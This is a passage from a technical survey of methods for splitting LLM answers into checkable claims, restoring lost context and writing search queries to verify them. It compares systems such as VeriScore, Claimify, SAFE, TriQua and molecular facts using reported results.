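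VeriScore extracts and revises claims in a single step, using a sliding window. The model works on one marked sentence at a time, but it also sees up to three sentences before it and one after. The user's question goes in front of the window. If there is no question and the paragraph has more than five sentences, the paragraph's first sentence goes there instead. With this context, the model can replace pronouns as it writes each claim. In the Marie Curie example, the window for "Eight years later she received a second one, in Physics" would include both earlier sentences, so the model could write that Marie Curie received a second Nobel Prize, in Physics, in 1911. This claim is easy to search for, but the verdict "contradicted" would no longer show that the year is right and only the field is wrong.

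The number of claims per sentence varies with the type of text, as one would hope. It was 0.03 for stories, or about one claim in 34 sentences, 0.92 for everyday chatbot conversations, 1.71 for simple explanations and 2.08 for biographies. The figure for biographies is less than half of FActScore's. For *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), annotators sorted 2,907 sentences from answers to Chinese questions. They labelled 2,484 as facts. Even though the answers were written to inform, the remaining sentences, about one in seven, had nothing to check. Of these, 258 were opinions, 64 were instructions and the rest, such as rhetorical questions, went into a fourth category.

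To compare VeriScore with SAFE, Song and colleagues showed three raters the claims that each method had extracted from 120 texts. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments, and in 19 of those the preference was slight. They favoured VeriScore even for biographies. The instructions helped VeriScore somewhat because they asked for the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce. Song and colleagues also ran SAFE without its relevance filter to save time and money, but the filter would probably not have changed the outcome, because in the five-text test it removed more good claims than bad ones.

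### Claimify: refusing to guess

Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft Research, separates the decisions that VeriScore makes in one step. It splits an answer into sentences and passes each one through selection, disambiguation and decomposition. A language model performs all three, using the question and some neighbouring sentences as context.

In the selection step, the model determines whether a sentence contains anything verifiable. It can drop the sentence, keep it unchanged, or rewrite it to remove the unverifiable part. The right choice can depend heavily on context. The list item "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be a recommendation or a description of something a company has done, and only the line introducing the list would show which. Metropolitansky and Larson warn that this line may fall outside the few sentences given to the model.

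Disambiguation deals with sentences that have more than one possible meaning. In "They will update the policy next year", the reader may not know who "they" are, which policy it is or which year. Grammar can also be ambiguous. If a writer states that AI has helped renewable energy and sustainable farming at Company A and Company B, each company may have benefited in both areas or in only one. If a writer states that John emphasized the support he received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship", it's unclear whether John made the point about mentorship or the writer added it.

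Claimify uses a language model to check whether a group of readers would probably agree on one meaning of a sentence, given the context. They would agree if the text mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, but not if it only calls both companies environmental pioneers. When readers wouldn't agree, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, not even the clear parts. This happened to 5.4% of sentences with Mistral Large, 3.2% with GPT-4o and 2.4% with DeepSeek-V3.

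When Claimify skips an ambiguous sentence, any false statement in it goes unchecked. But guessing the meaning could lead to a verdict on the wrong reading, which would be worse than no verdict as long as the user can see which sentences Claimify skipped. Claimify is less good at detecting missing information. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" can't be checked properly without a date, but Claimify may accept it because no phrase in it has two meanings.

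The last step, decomposition, turns the clarified sentence into claims. The model puts anything it inferred from context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A reader can then see which parts of a claim come from the sentence and which are the model's interpretation.

### Measuring what the extracted claims leave out

Metropolitansky and Larson also developed ways to measure the quality of extracted claims. One is to check whether the text entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true whenever the text is. The text doesn't have to be true, so a faithful extractor should turn a false sentence into a false claim. This check catches invented or distorted claims, but a claim can pass without being useful. For example, the text about Longwood House entails that the house is a place.

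The other measure is coverage, which they assess at the level of elements, the separate pieces of information in a sentence. Their example is "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes." Of its three elements (the flag is iconic, it has 50 stars, and it has 13 stripes), only the last two are verifiable. Suppose one method extracts that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes, while another extracts the two numbers. A sentence-level measure would rate them equally, because both identify the sentence as containing something to check. At the element level, the first method includes the unverifiable element and misses the two verifiable ones, while the second makes no mistakes.

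One study tested four claim extraction methods, all running on GPT-4o, on BingCheck, a set of 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three people labelled the answers' 6,490 sentences and found a factual claim in 63% of them. One of the methods, DnD, splits sentences and adds context in a single step, without special instructions for sentences that have nothing to check.

| Method | Claims that the text entails | Sentences classified correctly | Verifiable elements captured | Unverifiable elements left out |
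|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 79.0% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 65.0% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 63.7% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

SAFE and DnD barely distinguished factual sentences from others, since a program that extracted something from every sentence would classify 63% of them correctly. They captured most of the verifiable information because they extracted nearly everything. VeriScore's claims contained almost no opinions or advice, but it missed 44% of the verifiable elements, and a pipeline can't find a hallucination in a claim it never extracts. These omissions also matter for interpreting the earlier rater study, because raters may notice a silly claim more easily than a missing one.

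Claimify did well on both counts, and its selection step contributed most. Metropolitansky and Larson measure element-level coverage by averaging the F1 scores for verifiable and unverifiable elements. Claimify scored 83.7, compared with 54.4 without selection and 75.9 without disambiguation. It scored 74.7 when selection could accept or reject whole sentences but not rewrite them. The four methods had much more similar results on a separate test of whether missing context changes a verdict.

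The results come from one set of answers, and the developers of Claimify also designed the measure. GPT-4o identified the elements and judged whether the claims covered them, and the analysis includes only the 81% of sentences on which its labels matched the human ones. When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 sentences by hand, they agreed with 97% of the coverage judgments. Judging errors alone are unlikely to explain such large gaps between the methods.

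### How small should a claim be?

Neither entailment nor coverage determines how finely to split a sentence. The claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban divides naturally into one claim per state. But Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could also extract the claims that at least one state has implemented such a ban, that California has implemented some kind of ban, and that California exists. They see no clear stopping point, and they leave atomicity out of their evaluation.

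Others have tried to define where splitting should stop. Zhang and colleagues draw on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, and require an atomic claim to be indivisible, complete in meaning, verifiable and understandable without context. They acknowledge that the definition has long been contentious. Their annotators found about two claims per factual sentence, compared with 4.4 in FActScore, although the texts and languages differ. Song and colleagues call their own definition a working one, and can't decide whether the Chuck Norris sentence describes one state, or an event and two states.

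A rule based on grammar does give a definite answer. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) splits a claim if it joins two statements that each have a subject and verb, or if it contains an adverbial clause or a relative clause with its own subject. The paper proves that repeated splitting by this rule must end, provided that the software analyses the grammar correctly. That guarantee doesn't hold when a language model repairs its own claims, because it can create a new compound claim while fixing another, so the model is allowed only one attempt. However, a sentence's grammar doesn't always show how many facts it contains. The rule leaves the claim about California and New York whole, since "California and New York" is one subject. It also splits claims at "because" clauses, which can break up a causal explanation. The Chuck Norris sentence stays whole only because it expresses the cause with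 a verb.

The main reason to split text into small claims is to show where an error is. Splitting also prevents a verifier from approving a long claim after checking only part of it. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the model repeatedly treated statements with several parts as one unit and accepted them on partial evidence.

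A long claim can also fail entirely because one detail is wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France had a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore treats this as one claim, so it fails completely if only the year is wrong. Splitting it produces the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million, without the year or the exclusion that make the number correct. TriQua keeps the details attached while searching and judging, but counts the population and its two qualifiers separately, so a wrong year lowers the score by a third.

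TriQua and VeriScore were compared on 157 of FActScore's ChatGPT biographies, with both running on Qwen3.5-397B, the main model in the study. TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. The advantage is small, and the comparison favours fine-grained counting because the human scores are based on counts of atomic facts.

A study of medical answers supports using larger claims. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had annotators combine 5,755 atomic claims from 276 answers into 2,524 units. For example, a laboratory value stayed with the normal range needed to interpret it. Six language models then judged the claims without a search. All six were better at identifying false claims when given the larger units, though the difference for the two weakest could have been due to chance. GPT-5.4's F1 for false claims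 rose from 0.32 to 0.43. Among the claims that annotators had merged, those involving causal and conditional reasoning showed the largest gain, as the "solidified" example suggests.

When Iqbal and colleagues rewrote the atomic claims to stand alone but didn't combine them, the clearer wording produced about a quarter of the gain seen with merged claims. The rest came from the grouping, which has to be done well. When GPT-5.4 rather than human annotators combined the claims, four of the six models did worse than with atomic claims. The annotators also deliberately kept some facts apart, including isolated errors surrounded by correct statements, where a larger unit could hide the mistake.

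This evidence favours splitting a sentence when its parts can be true independently, and keeping it whole when one part explains or limits another. Splitting text into small facts, as FActScore does, is therefore reasonable for biographies but poor for a diagnosis. A pipeline that used the same rule for both would either split diagnoses too finely or biographies too coarsely.

### Letting the sentence decide

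*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) varies the amount of splitting by sentence. A model first removes sentences with nothing to check and replaces pronouns in the others. It then lists the pairs of entities that each remaining sentence connects. For the sentence about Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize, the pairs might link the prize to her, to Pierre Curie, to Henri Becquerel and to 1903. The pairs form a graph, with entities as points and connections as lines.

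A program estimates how complex the sentence is by counting the steps between the two entities furthest apart in this graph. The Curie sentence has a distance of two, since every path goes through the prize. If the distance is at most three and the graph is connected, the verifier judges the whole sentence against ten Google snippets. Otherwise, it judges each pair separately, with the full sentence as context. The sentence counts as contradicted if any pair is contradicted, and as supported only if every pair is supported. If no pair is contradicted but some remain unsettled, ElementCheck turns the unsettled pairs into new claims, searches again and judges them a second time.

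The main test used 5,020 sentences, 82% of them supported, from 380 long responses. With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck checked an average of 17.5 sentences per response, compared with 34 claims for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE. It needed 26 model calls, while VeriScore needed 45 and SAFE 125.

Wang and colleagues measure quality by multiplying the share of sentences that receive a verdict by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for supported sentences and the accuracy for unsupported ones. Across this test and two scientific ones, ElementCheck scored 52.4, SAFE 51.6 and VeriScore 47.4. SAFE came close only because it gave almost every sentence a verdict; its balanced accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. With a larger model, Qwen3-235B, ElementCheck scored 65.9 and VeriScore 54.1.

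Much of ElementCheck's lead over VeriScore with GPT-4o-mini came from covering more sentences. On 2,468 sentences that both judged, their balanced accuracy was nearly the same, at 73.8% for ElementCheck and 74.4% for VeriScore. ElementCheck did better when both also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from those with too little evidence, scoring 57.1% to VeriScore's 51.8%.

Checking only some sentences closely seems to matter more than using the graph to choose them. Using the graph reduced the share of sentences that ElementCheck checked a second time from 58.6% to 21.4%, with no loss of accuracy. But in a simplified experiment where every selection method chose the same number of sentences, the graph achieved a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, compared with 65.1% to 65.7% for choosing by length, by number of entities or at random.

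The results also do not show that whole sentences lead to more accurate verdicts than carefully extracted claims. Wang and colleagues gave the same preselected sentences to DnDScore and VeriFact, two newer systems that split sentences into claims. These systems reached balanced accuracies of 68.7% and 69.6%, compared with 68.8% for ElementCheck, and both did slightly better than ElementCheck with three labels. ElementCheck reaches similar accuracy with fewer steps, but its verdicts are less specific. If the sentence about the 1903 prize named the wrong co-winner, ElementCheck could label it contradicted, but an editor would still have to work out which detail was wrong.

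## What context is lost when claims are checked alone?

In most pipelines, the verifier receives one claim and its evidence but not the text the claim came from. Context from the surrounding sentences is lost unless the splitter adds it to the claim. In the Marie Curie passage, a poor splitter could turn "Eight years later she received a second one, in Physics" into "She received a second one, in Physics", which a search can't confirm or refute because nothing identifies "she" or "one".

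A partial repair can do more harm. If the splitter restores the names but drops "second", the claim becomes "Marie Curie received a Nobel Prize in Physics". That is true because of her 1903 prize, so the pipeline would approve the only false statement in the passage.

### What goes missing

The easiest loss to spot is what words such as "she" and "one" referred to in an earlier sentence. In an example from Tran and colleagues, their program splits a sentence about Albert Einstein at "and". The second half starts with "He", so a rule flags it as incomplete and a repair step puts Einstein's name back. Restoring the name would not fix the Curie claim, because "one" would still refer to nothing.

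An ambiguous name is hard to notice because the claim looks complete. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley written by an open model, Llama-2-13b-chat. The biography gives his birth year as 1936, which belongs to a swimmer, and his death year as 1970, which belongs to a man in American football. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, so a checker that searches all of Wikipedia would score it 100%, although no such person existed. FActScore's program searches only one person's page, but that helps only if someone has already decided which Dick Hanley the text is about.

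Splitters also drop conditions, dates and comparisons. In one example from *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an answer said the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the claim about the price drop without the condition. Another example in the paper is the claim that the Intel i7 4770K is "an older processor", which leaves out what it is older than.

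Finally, splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose the link between them. *LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth." Mars does have less mass, and it does rotate more slowly, so both claims pass. But a planet's mass doesn't directly determine how fast it rotates, and checking the two claims separately doesn't test whether one explains the other.

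These losses occur even in pipelines designed to prevent them. Liu and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers by two language models. SAFE had already replaced vague references, yet 12.7% of the claims were still incomplete. Of these, 51% lacked a condition, 38% were ambiguous and 6% lacked one side of a comparison. On average, each answer also contained 1.24 links of time or cause that were missing from all of its claims. The sample covered only 14 prompts. The true rate of incomplete claims could be somewhat lower, because a claim counted as incomplete if a single annotator was confident that it was.

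### Writing the context back in

The usual remedy is decontextualization, or rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning when read alone. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, the model rewrites each sentence before splitting it. It replaces pronouns, partial names and abbreviations, but only if the full form appears in the question or the surrounding text. If the sentence still has several reasonable meanings, the model extracts nothing from it, as in Claimify.

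Rewriting before splitting also worked best in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which compares models' atomic facts with human-written ones for 635 sentences. The best set-up used Gemini 3 Pro, split the rewritten text one sentence at a time and reached an F1 of 81.8. Splitting a whole response in one pass gave lower scores. The test measures how closely a model's facts match a human's, so it doesn't show whether the verdicts improved.

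Rewriting a claim can make it harder to verify, because the evidence must confirm every added detail. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses the claim that "she" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships, in a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, since the medal belongs to another woman of that name. Adding "the Swedish footballer" makes clear which woman is meant. If a rewriter also added her date of birth and club, an article that confirmed a true claim about her might not support the longer version, since few articles about her career mention all of these details.

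A rewriter can also add details that the text doesn't contain. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger noticed this in some of VeriScore's claims when they compared it with TriQua on 200 GPT-4 answers about a wide range of subjects. Their main judge model rated 98.0% of VeriScore's claims as able to stand alone, compared with 95.4% of TriQua's. But the text entailed only 97.0% of VeriScore's claims, compared with 98.5% of TriQua's. The differences are small, but they suggest that a method that adds more context also adds more unsupported details.

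### Molecular Facts: enough detail and no more

Gunjal and Durrett call a claim with the right amount of context a molecular fact, and define it by two criteria. Let $c$ be a claim from a response $r$ to a prompt $x$, and let $I(c \mid x, r)$ be its meaning to someone who has read both. The first criterion, decontextuality, is that the rewritten claim $m$ must have this same meaning when read alone. The second, minimality, decides between the rewrites that pass. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of these rewrites and $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support $m$, the best choice is

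$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

The rewriter should choose the version of a claim that the most documents could confirm. "Jason Martin, a rugby player" is therefore better than "Jason Martin, a former player for the North Queensland Cowboys", if both identify the same man.

Nobody can count all the supporting documents, so in practice GPT-4 Turbo approximates the rule in two steps. It first identifies the claim's main subject and checks its stored knowledge for several people with that name. If it finds them, as with Charles Osgood but not Julius Robert Oppenheimer, it picks a type of detail that would distinguish them, such as profession or year of birth. It then rewrites the claim using the original response and any type of detail it picked. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the first step relies on the model's stored knowledge, which could introduce errors,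 and that the method always forces a choice even if the text doesn't make clear who is meant.

To measure the harm from too much detail, Gunjal and Durrett rewrote 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers in two ways, with SAFE's instructions and with a simpler prompt. One claim, "The album was released in 2018", became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album, which added the fact that the album is a compilation. They then had a model write an article that supported everything in the answer except one such extra fact, and checked whether the article supported the original claim but not the rewritten one.

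This happened to 3.9% of the claims with SAFE's instructions and 13.4% with the simpler prompt. Some of the added details were necessary, such as "In the US" before a claim that taxes are due by April 15. After reviewing the cases by hand, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that 1.7% of claims had needless and harmful detail with SAFE's instructions and 9.6% with the simpler prompt. In biographies with 35 claims each, that would be about one such claim every two biographies with SAFE's instructions and about three per biography with the simpler prompt.

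Their other experiment tested the opposite problem, too little detail, using 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies of people who share a name. The verifier compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name, and a "supported" verdict counted as correct only if it was based on the right person's page. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Version of the claim | Average length in words | Correct verdicts | Unsupported claims caught, of 116 |
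|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact, not rewritten | 7.6 | 68.7% | 26 |
| SAFE's rewriting | 9.9 | 73.4% | 37 |
| Simple rewriting | 15.6 | 76.2% | 39 |
| Molecular fact | 15.0 | 74.7% | 45 |

Every kind of rewriting helped. With atomic facts, 16.2% of all claims were true but matched the pages of more than one person, and molecular facts reduced this to 9.2%. However, the share of claims that were true but matched no page rose from 1.8% to 4.8%.

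The case for molecular facts over simple rewriting is weaker. Molecular facts caught six more unsupported claims than simple rewriting, but they still missed 71 of the 116 and gave fewer correct verdicts overall. Gunjal and Durrett also reviewed 25 claims by hand and judged that 13 of the molecular versions had the right amount of detail, compared with six of SAFE's and four of the simple ones. SAFE's versions were mostly still ambiguous, while the simple ones mostly had too much detail. This supports their argument about balance, but 25 claims is a very small sample.

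### Keeping the context outside the claim

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) argue in *DNDSCORE* that decomposition and decontextualization conflict, because the first isolates a single fact while the second adds information. Suppose a rewriter produces "Marie Curie, the Polish-born physicist, received her second Nobel Prize, in Physics, in 1911". This sentence contains several facts, and a verifier can't determine which one to judge.

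DnDScore therefore gives the verifier both the claim and its context. In the Curie example, the claim could be that her second prize was in Physics, with the longer sentence as context. The verifier would use the context to identify who and what the claim is about but would judge only the field of the prize, so a wrong year in the context should not make the claim fail.

The order of the steps can also affect the score. If decontextualization comes first, the splitter can turn the added details into separate claims. If several sentences gained the phrase "the Polish-born physicist", for example, the splitter might produce the same easily verified claim several times. If splitting comes first, the details stay inside the claims, and any one of them can make its claim fail. Wanner and colleagues found that the factuality score depends on how a pipeline splits, rewrites and verifies claims,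 so two pipelines can score the same text differently even if their results don't conflict on any fact in it.

Chiang and Lee handle ambiguous names by keeping related claims together instead of lengthening each one. Their measure, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group and checks every claim in the group against only that page. One biography of the historian John Hemming that included details about two other men with his name scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore. Another text covered two men called Joseph F. Smith, a president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and a politician from Pennsylvania. It made clear that they were different people, so it scored the same on both measures, 87%.

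Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and had models write biographies from Wikipedia passages. When human annotators scored a sample, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore for two open models, Llama-13b-chat and Tulu-v2-13b. ChatGPT mixed people up much less. The names were chosen to cause confusion, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary biographies.

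### Does the missing context change the verdict?

People often disagree about whether a claim can stand alone, and Metropolitansky and Larson argue that how complete it looks is not a reliable test. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but in their example it comes from a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles, in which Smith's support for regulation clashed with the host's free-market views. A search might find that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare, and the verifier would reject the claim even though this evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence. By contrast, a claim that "the court" helped George W. Bush become president by halting the Florida recount looks incomplete, but "the court" can only mean the US Supreme Court.

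Their test therefore counts missing context as a problem only if adding it changes the verdict or the grounds for it. For each extracted claim, GPT-4o writes a second version that includes all the relevant context from the source. The pipeline searches for evidence on both versions and compares the verdicts. If the evidence supports the extracted claim, the verifier also checks whether the same evidence supports the second version.

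The last check catches cases in which the verdict is right for the wrong reason. Suppose the text states that Miller "has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", and the splitter extracts only that Miller has been described as an architect. A search might return a page about John Miller, who designs buildings, and the claim would pass. The full claim would also pass, based on evidence about Trump's adviser Stephen Miller. The verdict is therefore correct, but the pipeline would show the reader a page about the wrong man.

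The test used claims from the same Microsoft Copilot answers as the coverage experiment. The table groups the published results for evidence from Google.

| Effect of adding the missing context | Claimify | VeriScore | DnD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None was missing | 16.3% | 13.2% | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| No change in verdict or grounds | 58.4% | 59.8% | 59.4% | 61.9% |
| The search got worse | 5.8% | 5.3% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
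| Same verdict on different grounds | 7.9% | 9.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Different verdict | 11.5% | 11.9% | 13.0% | 12.5% |

More than 80% of claims lacked some context, but for most of them this made no difference. The row where the search got worse covers about one claim in 17. For these claims, searching with the short version found evidence that supported the full version, but searching with the full version found no support, so added detail again made the search worse.

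Metropolitansky and Larson count the first three rows as good results, which gives Claimify 80.6% and the other methods about 78%. Claimify's lead is statistically significant with evidence from Google, but with evidence from Bing, its lead over VeriScore is not. The lead doesn't seem to come from Claimify's disambiguation step, since removing that step made no significant difference. Some verdicts may also have changed for reasons unrelated to context, because differently worded searches can return different pages for the same fact.

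### Repairing incomplete claims

VeriFact adds a repair stage after SAFE extracts and rewrites the claims. Three language models look for claims that are ambiguous or lack a condition or comparison. If any model flags a claim, a model rewrites it using the reason given for the flag. To find missing links of time or cause, a program compares the claims with the original text and lists any wording that appears in none of the claims. The models then decide whether any of that wording, such as "due to" or "afterward", expresses such a link. If so, VeriFact adds a claim that states it.

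Using three models makes the detector sensitive but also produces false alarms. On average, a single model agreed only weakly with the human annotators, but together the three found 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing links. Liu and colleagues accept the false alarms because rewriting a claim that was already complete usually does no harm.

The main test used answers selected because SAFE had extracted many incomplete claims from them or missed many links, so the error rates are much higher than the 12.7% in the first sample. The Factcheck-GPT and VERIFY pipelines also rewrite claims to stand alone.

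| Method | Incomplete claims | Missing links per answer | Human-written facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 41.7% | 1.46 | 72.5% |
| VERIFY | 43.4% | 0.51 | 78.7% |
| VeriFact | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |

VERIFY missed fewer links because it extracts fewer, longer claims, but errors are harder to locate in longer claims. The comparison may somewhat favour VeriFact, since GPT-4o graded the results and was also one of VeriFact's three detectors. But a version that used only the open model Qwen 2.5-32B as a detector left just 26.7% of claims incomplete, so most of the improvement seems real.

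When annotators completed the incomplete claims by hand, 24.9% of the claims received a different label. Among these, the number of supported claims fell sharply and the number of contradicted ones rose, so incomplete claims had been making the answers look more accurate than they were. If 12.7% of claims in ordinary answers are incomplete and a quarter of those change label, about 3% of all claims would be affected. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different samples. It is well below the 12.5% that Metropolitansky and Larson found for SAFE, perhaps because they added all the available context, whether or not a reader would need it.

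### Attaching the details to the fact

TriQua tries to avoid incomplete claims from the start. It represents facts as triples, like FLEEK, and attaches details such as dates and conditions as labelled qualifiers. The Curie claim could become:

> (Marie Curie; received; Nobel Prize), order: second, field: Physics, year: 1911

TriQua joins all of these parts into one search query, so the word "second" stays in the search. The verifier then marks any part that the evidence doesn't support. In this example, it should mark only the field, and the claim would score three out of four. Many facts need qualifiers, even in biographies. When Liu, Thoma and Rettinger ran TriQua on 157 ChatGPT biographies, 44% of the facts had at least one.

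RefChecker, unlike TriQua, uses triples without qualifiers. On the 200 more varied GPT-4 answers, the text entailed 98.5% of TriQua's facts but only 92.9% of RefChecker's, which suggests that plain triples often distort complicated statements. On the biographies, the two were almost equal, at 99.6% and 99.5%.

TriQua matched the human scores slightly better than VeriScore with all five language models tested, by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. Much of this advantage came from giving partial credit. When TriQua instead counted each fact and its qualifiers as a single unit, its average error with the main model rose by one point, to slightly more than VeriScore's. RefChecker ranked the biographies about as well as TriQua did. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger warn that checking every qualifier can make the verifier too strict.

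### Checking the links between claims

Checking claims one at a time can't catch an error in how two claims are linked, even if each claim is complete. Xie and colleagues built a collection of such errors, called LoReFact. For each of 1,080 prompts, GPT-4o wrote ten true and ten false claims and combined some of them into statements with a faulty link. It then worked these statements into a response of about 800 words. Annotators labelled 5,706 statements that link claims by cause, condition, time or concession (as in "although"), and judged the link false in 4,429 of them (78%).

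The checker LoRe-Factcheck makes each sentence self-contained and then examines it in two branches. One splits the sentence into atomic claims and verifies them as usual. The other uses GPT-4o to identify the type of link, if any, and searches Google for evidence about the link. Five language models then vote on whether the link holds. A sentence with a link gets half its score from each branch, so the sentence about Mars scores 50% instead of 100%.

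SAFE, VeriScore and Factcheck-GPT gave the responses average scores of 93.0, 93.3 and 89.2, while LoRe-Factcheck gave them 59.2. LoRe-Factcheck recognized 80.5% of the links, while the claims the other methods extracted preserved between 1% and 3%. One test case stated that bats use echolocation mainly at night because echolocation involves emitting sounds and interpreting the echoes. The three older methods approved every claim they extracted from this statement and gave it full marks.

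The results show that the older methods overlook false links, but they do not show that LoRe-Factcheck judges links well. It gave the right verdict on 73.7% of the links whose type it had identified correctly. Since 78% of links in the collection are false, a checker that rejected every link would probably have done at least as well. LoRe-Factcheck also tended to miss links that the text only implies, and it accepted the exaggerated claim that seasonal temperature differences would completely disappear if the Earth's axis were not tilted.

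The collection also makes the problem look more common than it is, because the faulty links were deliberately inserted using GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues ran a smaller test on 50 real political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, all chosen because they involved a logical link. There, the older methods preserved 22% to 52% of the links, and LoRe-Factcheck recognized 94%.

A text can mislead through the order in which it presents events, even if every statement in it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of deceptive stories made by rearranging true statements. Existing checkers, including ones that split the text into claims, scored below 65% on a measure of how well they separate deceptive texts from honest ones, where guessing scores 50%. The paper's own method, DoveScore, checks both individual facts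 and the order of events, and it outperformed the other claim-based methods by more than 8%.

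## What makes a good search query for a claim?

The verifier's only evidence is what the search returns, so a bad query can lead to the wrong verdict even when the claim is complete and clearly worded. A good query finds evidence that confirms or refutes the detail that might be wrong. Pages on the same topic aren't enough, because a page can mention everything in a claim without showing whether the claim is true.

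### The claim, keywords or a question

The simplest query is the claim itself, which takes no extra model call and leaves nothing out. FActScore can do roughly this because it searches only one person's Wikipedia page. On the open web, searching for a false claim can return pages that share its wording but concern someone else, or that repeat the same mistake.

A natural-language question keeps the relations between words that a shorter list of keywords loses. For the claim that the philosopher Auguste Comte saw reason as a tool for understanding what people observe, not as a source of knowledge, Xu and colleagues accept a question about Comte's view of the role of reason in acquiring knowledge. They reject the query "Auguste Comte reason knowledge source observation assertion" because it isn't natural language.

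A question can leave out the doubtful detail, so the search has to find it. For the false claim that Johann Strauss II was Mozart's father, Xu and colleagues recommend "Who is Mozart's father?" A page that answers this will name Leopold Mozart and so contradict the claim. FLEEK's questions about the objects of its triples work the same way. But the query writer has to guess which detail is wrong. If a claim states that Marie Curie shared the 1903 prize with Henri Becquerel, the error could be in the year or in either name.

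A yes-or-no question keeps the doubtful detail in the query without stating it as fact. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*, had a language model write ten such questions for each of 1,200 political claims. One speaker said emergency-room visits for salmonella and similar illnesses rose sharply when San Francisco banned plastic grocery bags. The questions included whether the city had banned the bags, whether such visits had increased afterwards, and whether the ban had caused the increase, a link the speaker had only implied.

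Searching with these questions found better documents than searching with the original claims. But those claims were long and had several parts, so some of the benefit probably came from splitting them up, which a hallucination-detection pipeline has already done by this stage.

### How queries go wrong

A vague query leaves out a detail needed to identify the fact. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) gives the example of a model that had to identify who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and named Renata Avila, who got the job later, instead of Pavel Richter.

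A query can also contain too many terms. Xu and colleagues reject a query about the symbolism of vines and grapes in Christianity because it also lists Christ, the Eucharist, spiritual growth and abundance. They keep only the part about symbolism. Pages that match many of the extra words may not explain the symbolism.

A query can also be clear and specific but aimed at the wrong detail. Searching for the father of Johann Strauss II won't reveal who Mozart's father was. In a subtler case, Chen and colleagues' system checked a politician's claim that no other country has as many gun deaths as the United States. One of its questions was whether the United States had the highest *rate* of gun deaths, but the claim was about the total number. The four documents the system then summarized all gave rates, and none of the summaries compared totals.

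Finally, a query can assume that the claim is true. The table gives hypothetical examples of how this and the other faults might affect a search about the false claim that Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was in Physics.

| Query | Likely results | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie Nobel Prize | Pages on both her prizes, many about 1903 | Too vague |
| Marie Curie second Nobel Prize Physics 1911 Warsaw Sorbonne radium husband | General biographies | Overloaded |
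| Second Nobel Prize in Physics | John Bardeen, who won the physics prize in 1956 and 1972 | Wrong person |
| Why did Marie Curie win a second Nobel Prize in Physics? | Pages on her work in physics | Assumes the claim is true |
| Marie Curie 1911 Nobel Prize field | Chemistry | None |

For someone as famous as Curie, a search engine would probably return the right page for most of these queries. The wording matters more for obscure subjects, where only one or two pages may contain the answer.

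Even the last query has a weakness, because it relies on the year the splitter calculated. If the splitter had written 1912, the query would be about a prize Curie never won. "Marie Curie second Nobel Prize field" avoids this risk, but only if the splitter kept the word "second".

A query writer that receives only the claim lacks any context the splitter dropped. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for AI search agents, therefore also gives the query writer the user's question and instructs it to restore any important missing context to the claim before writing a query.

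### Queries that favour one answer

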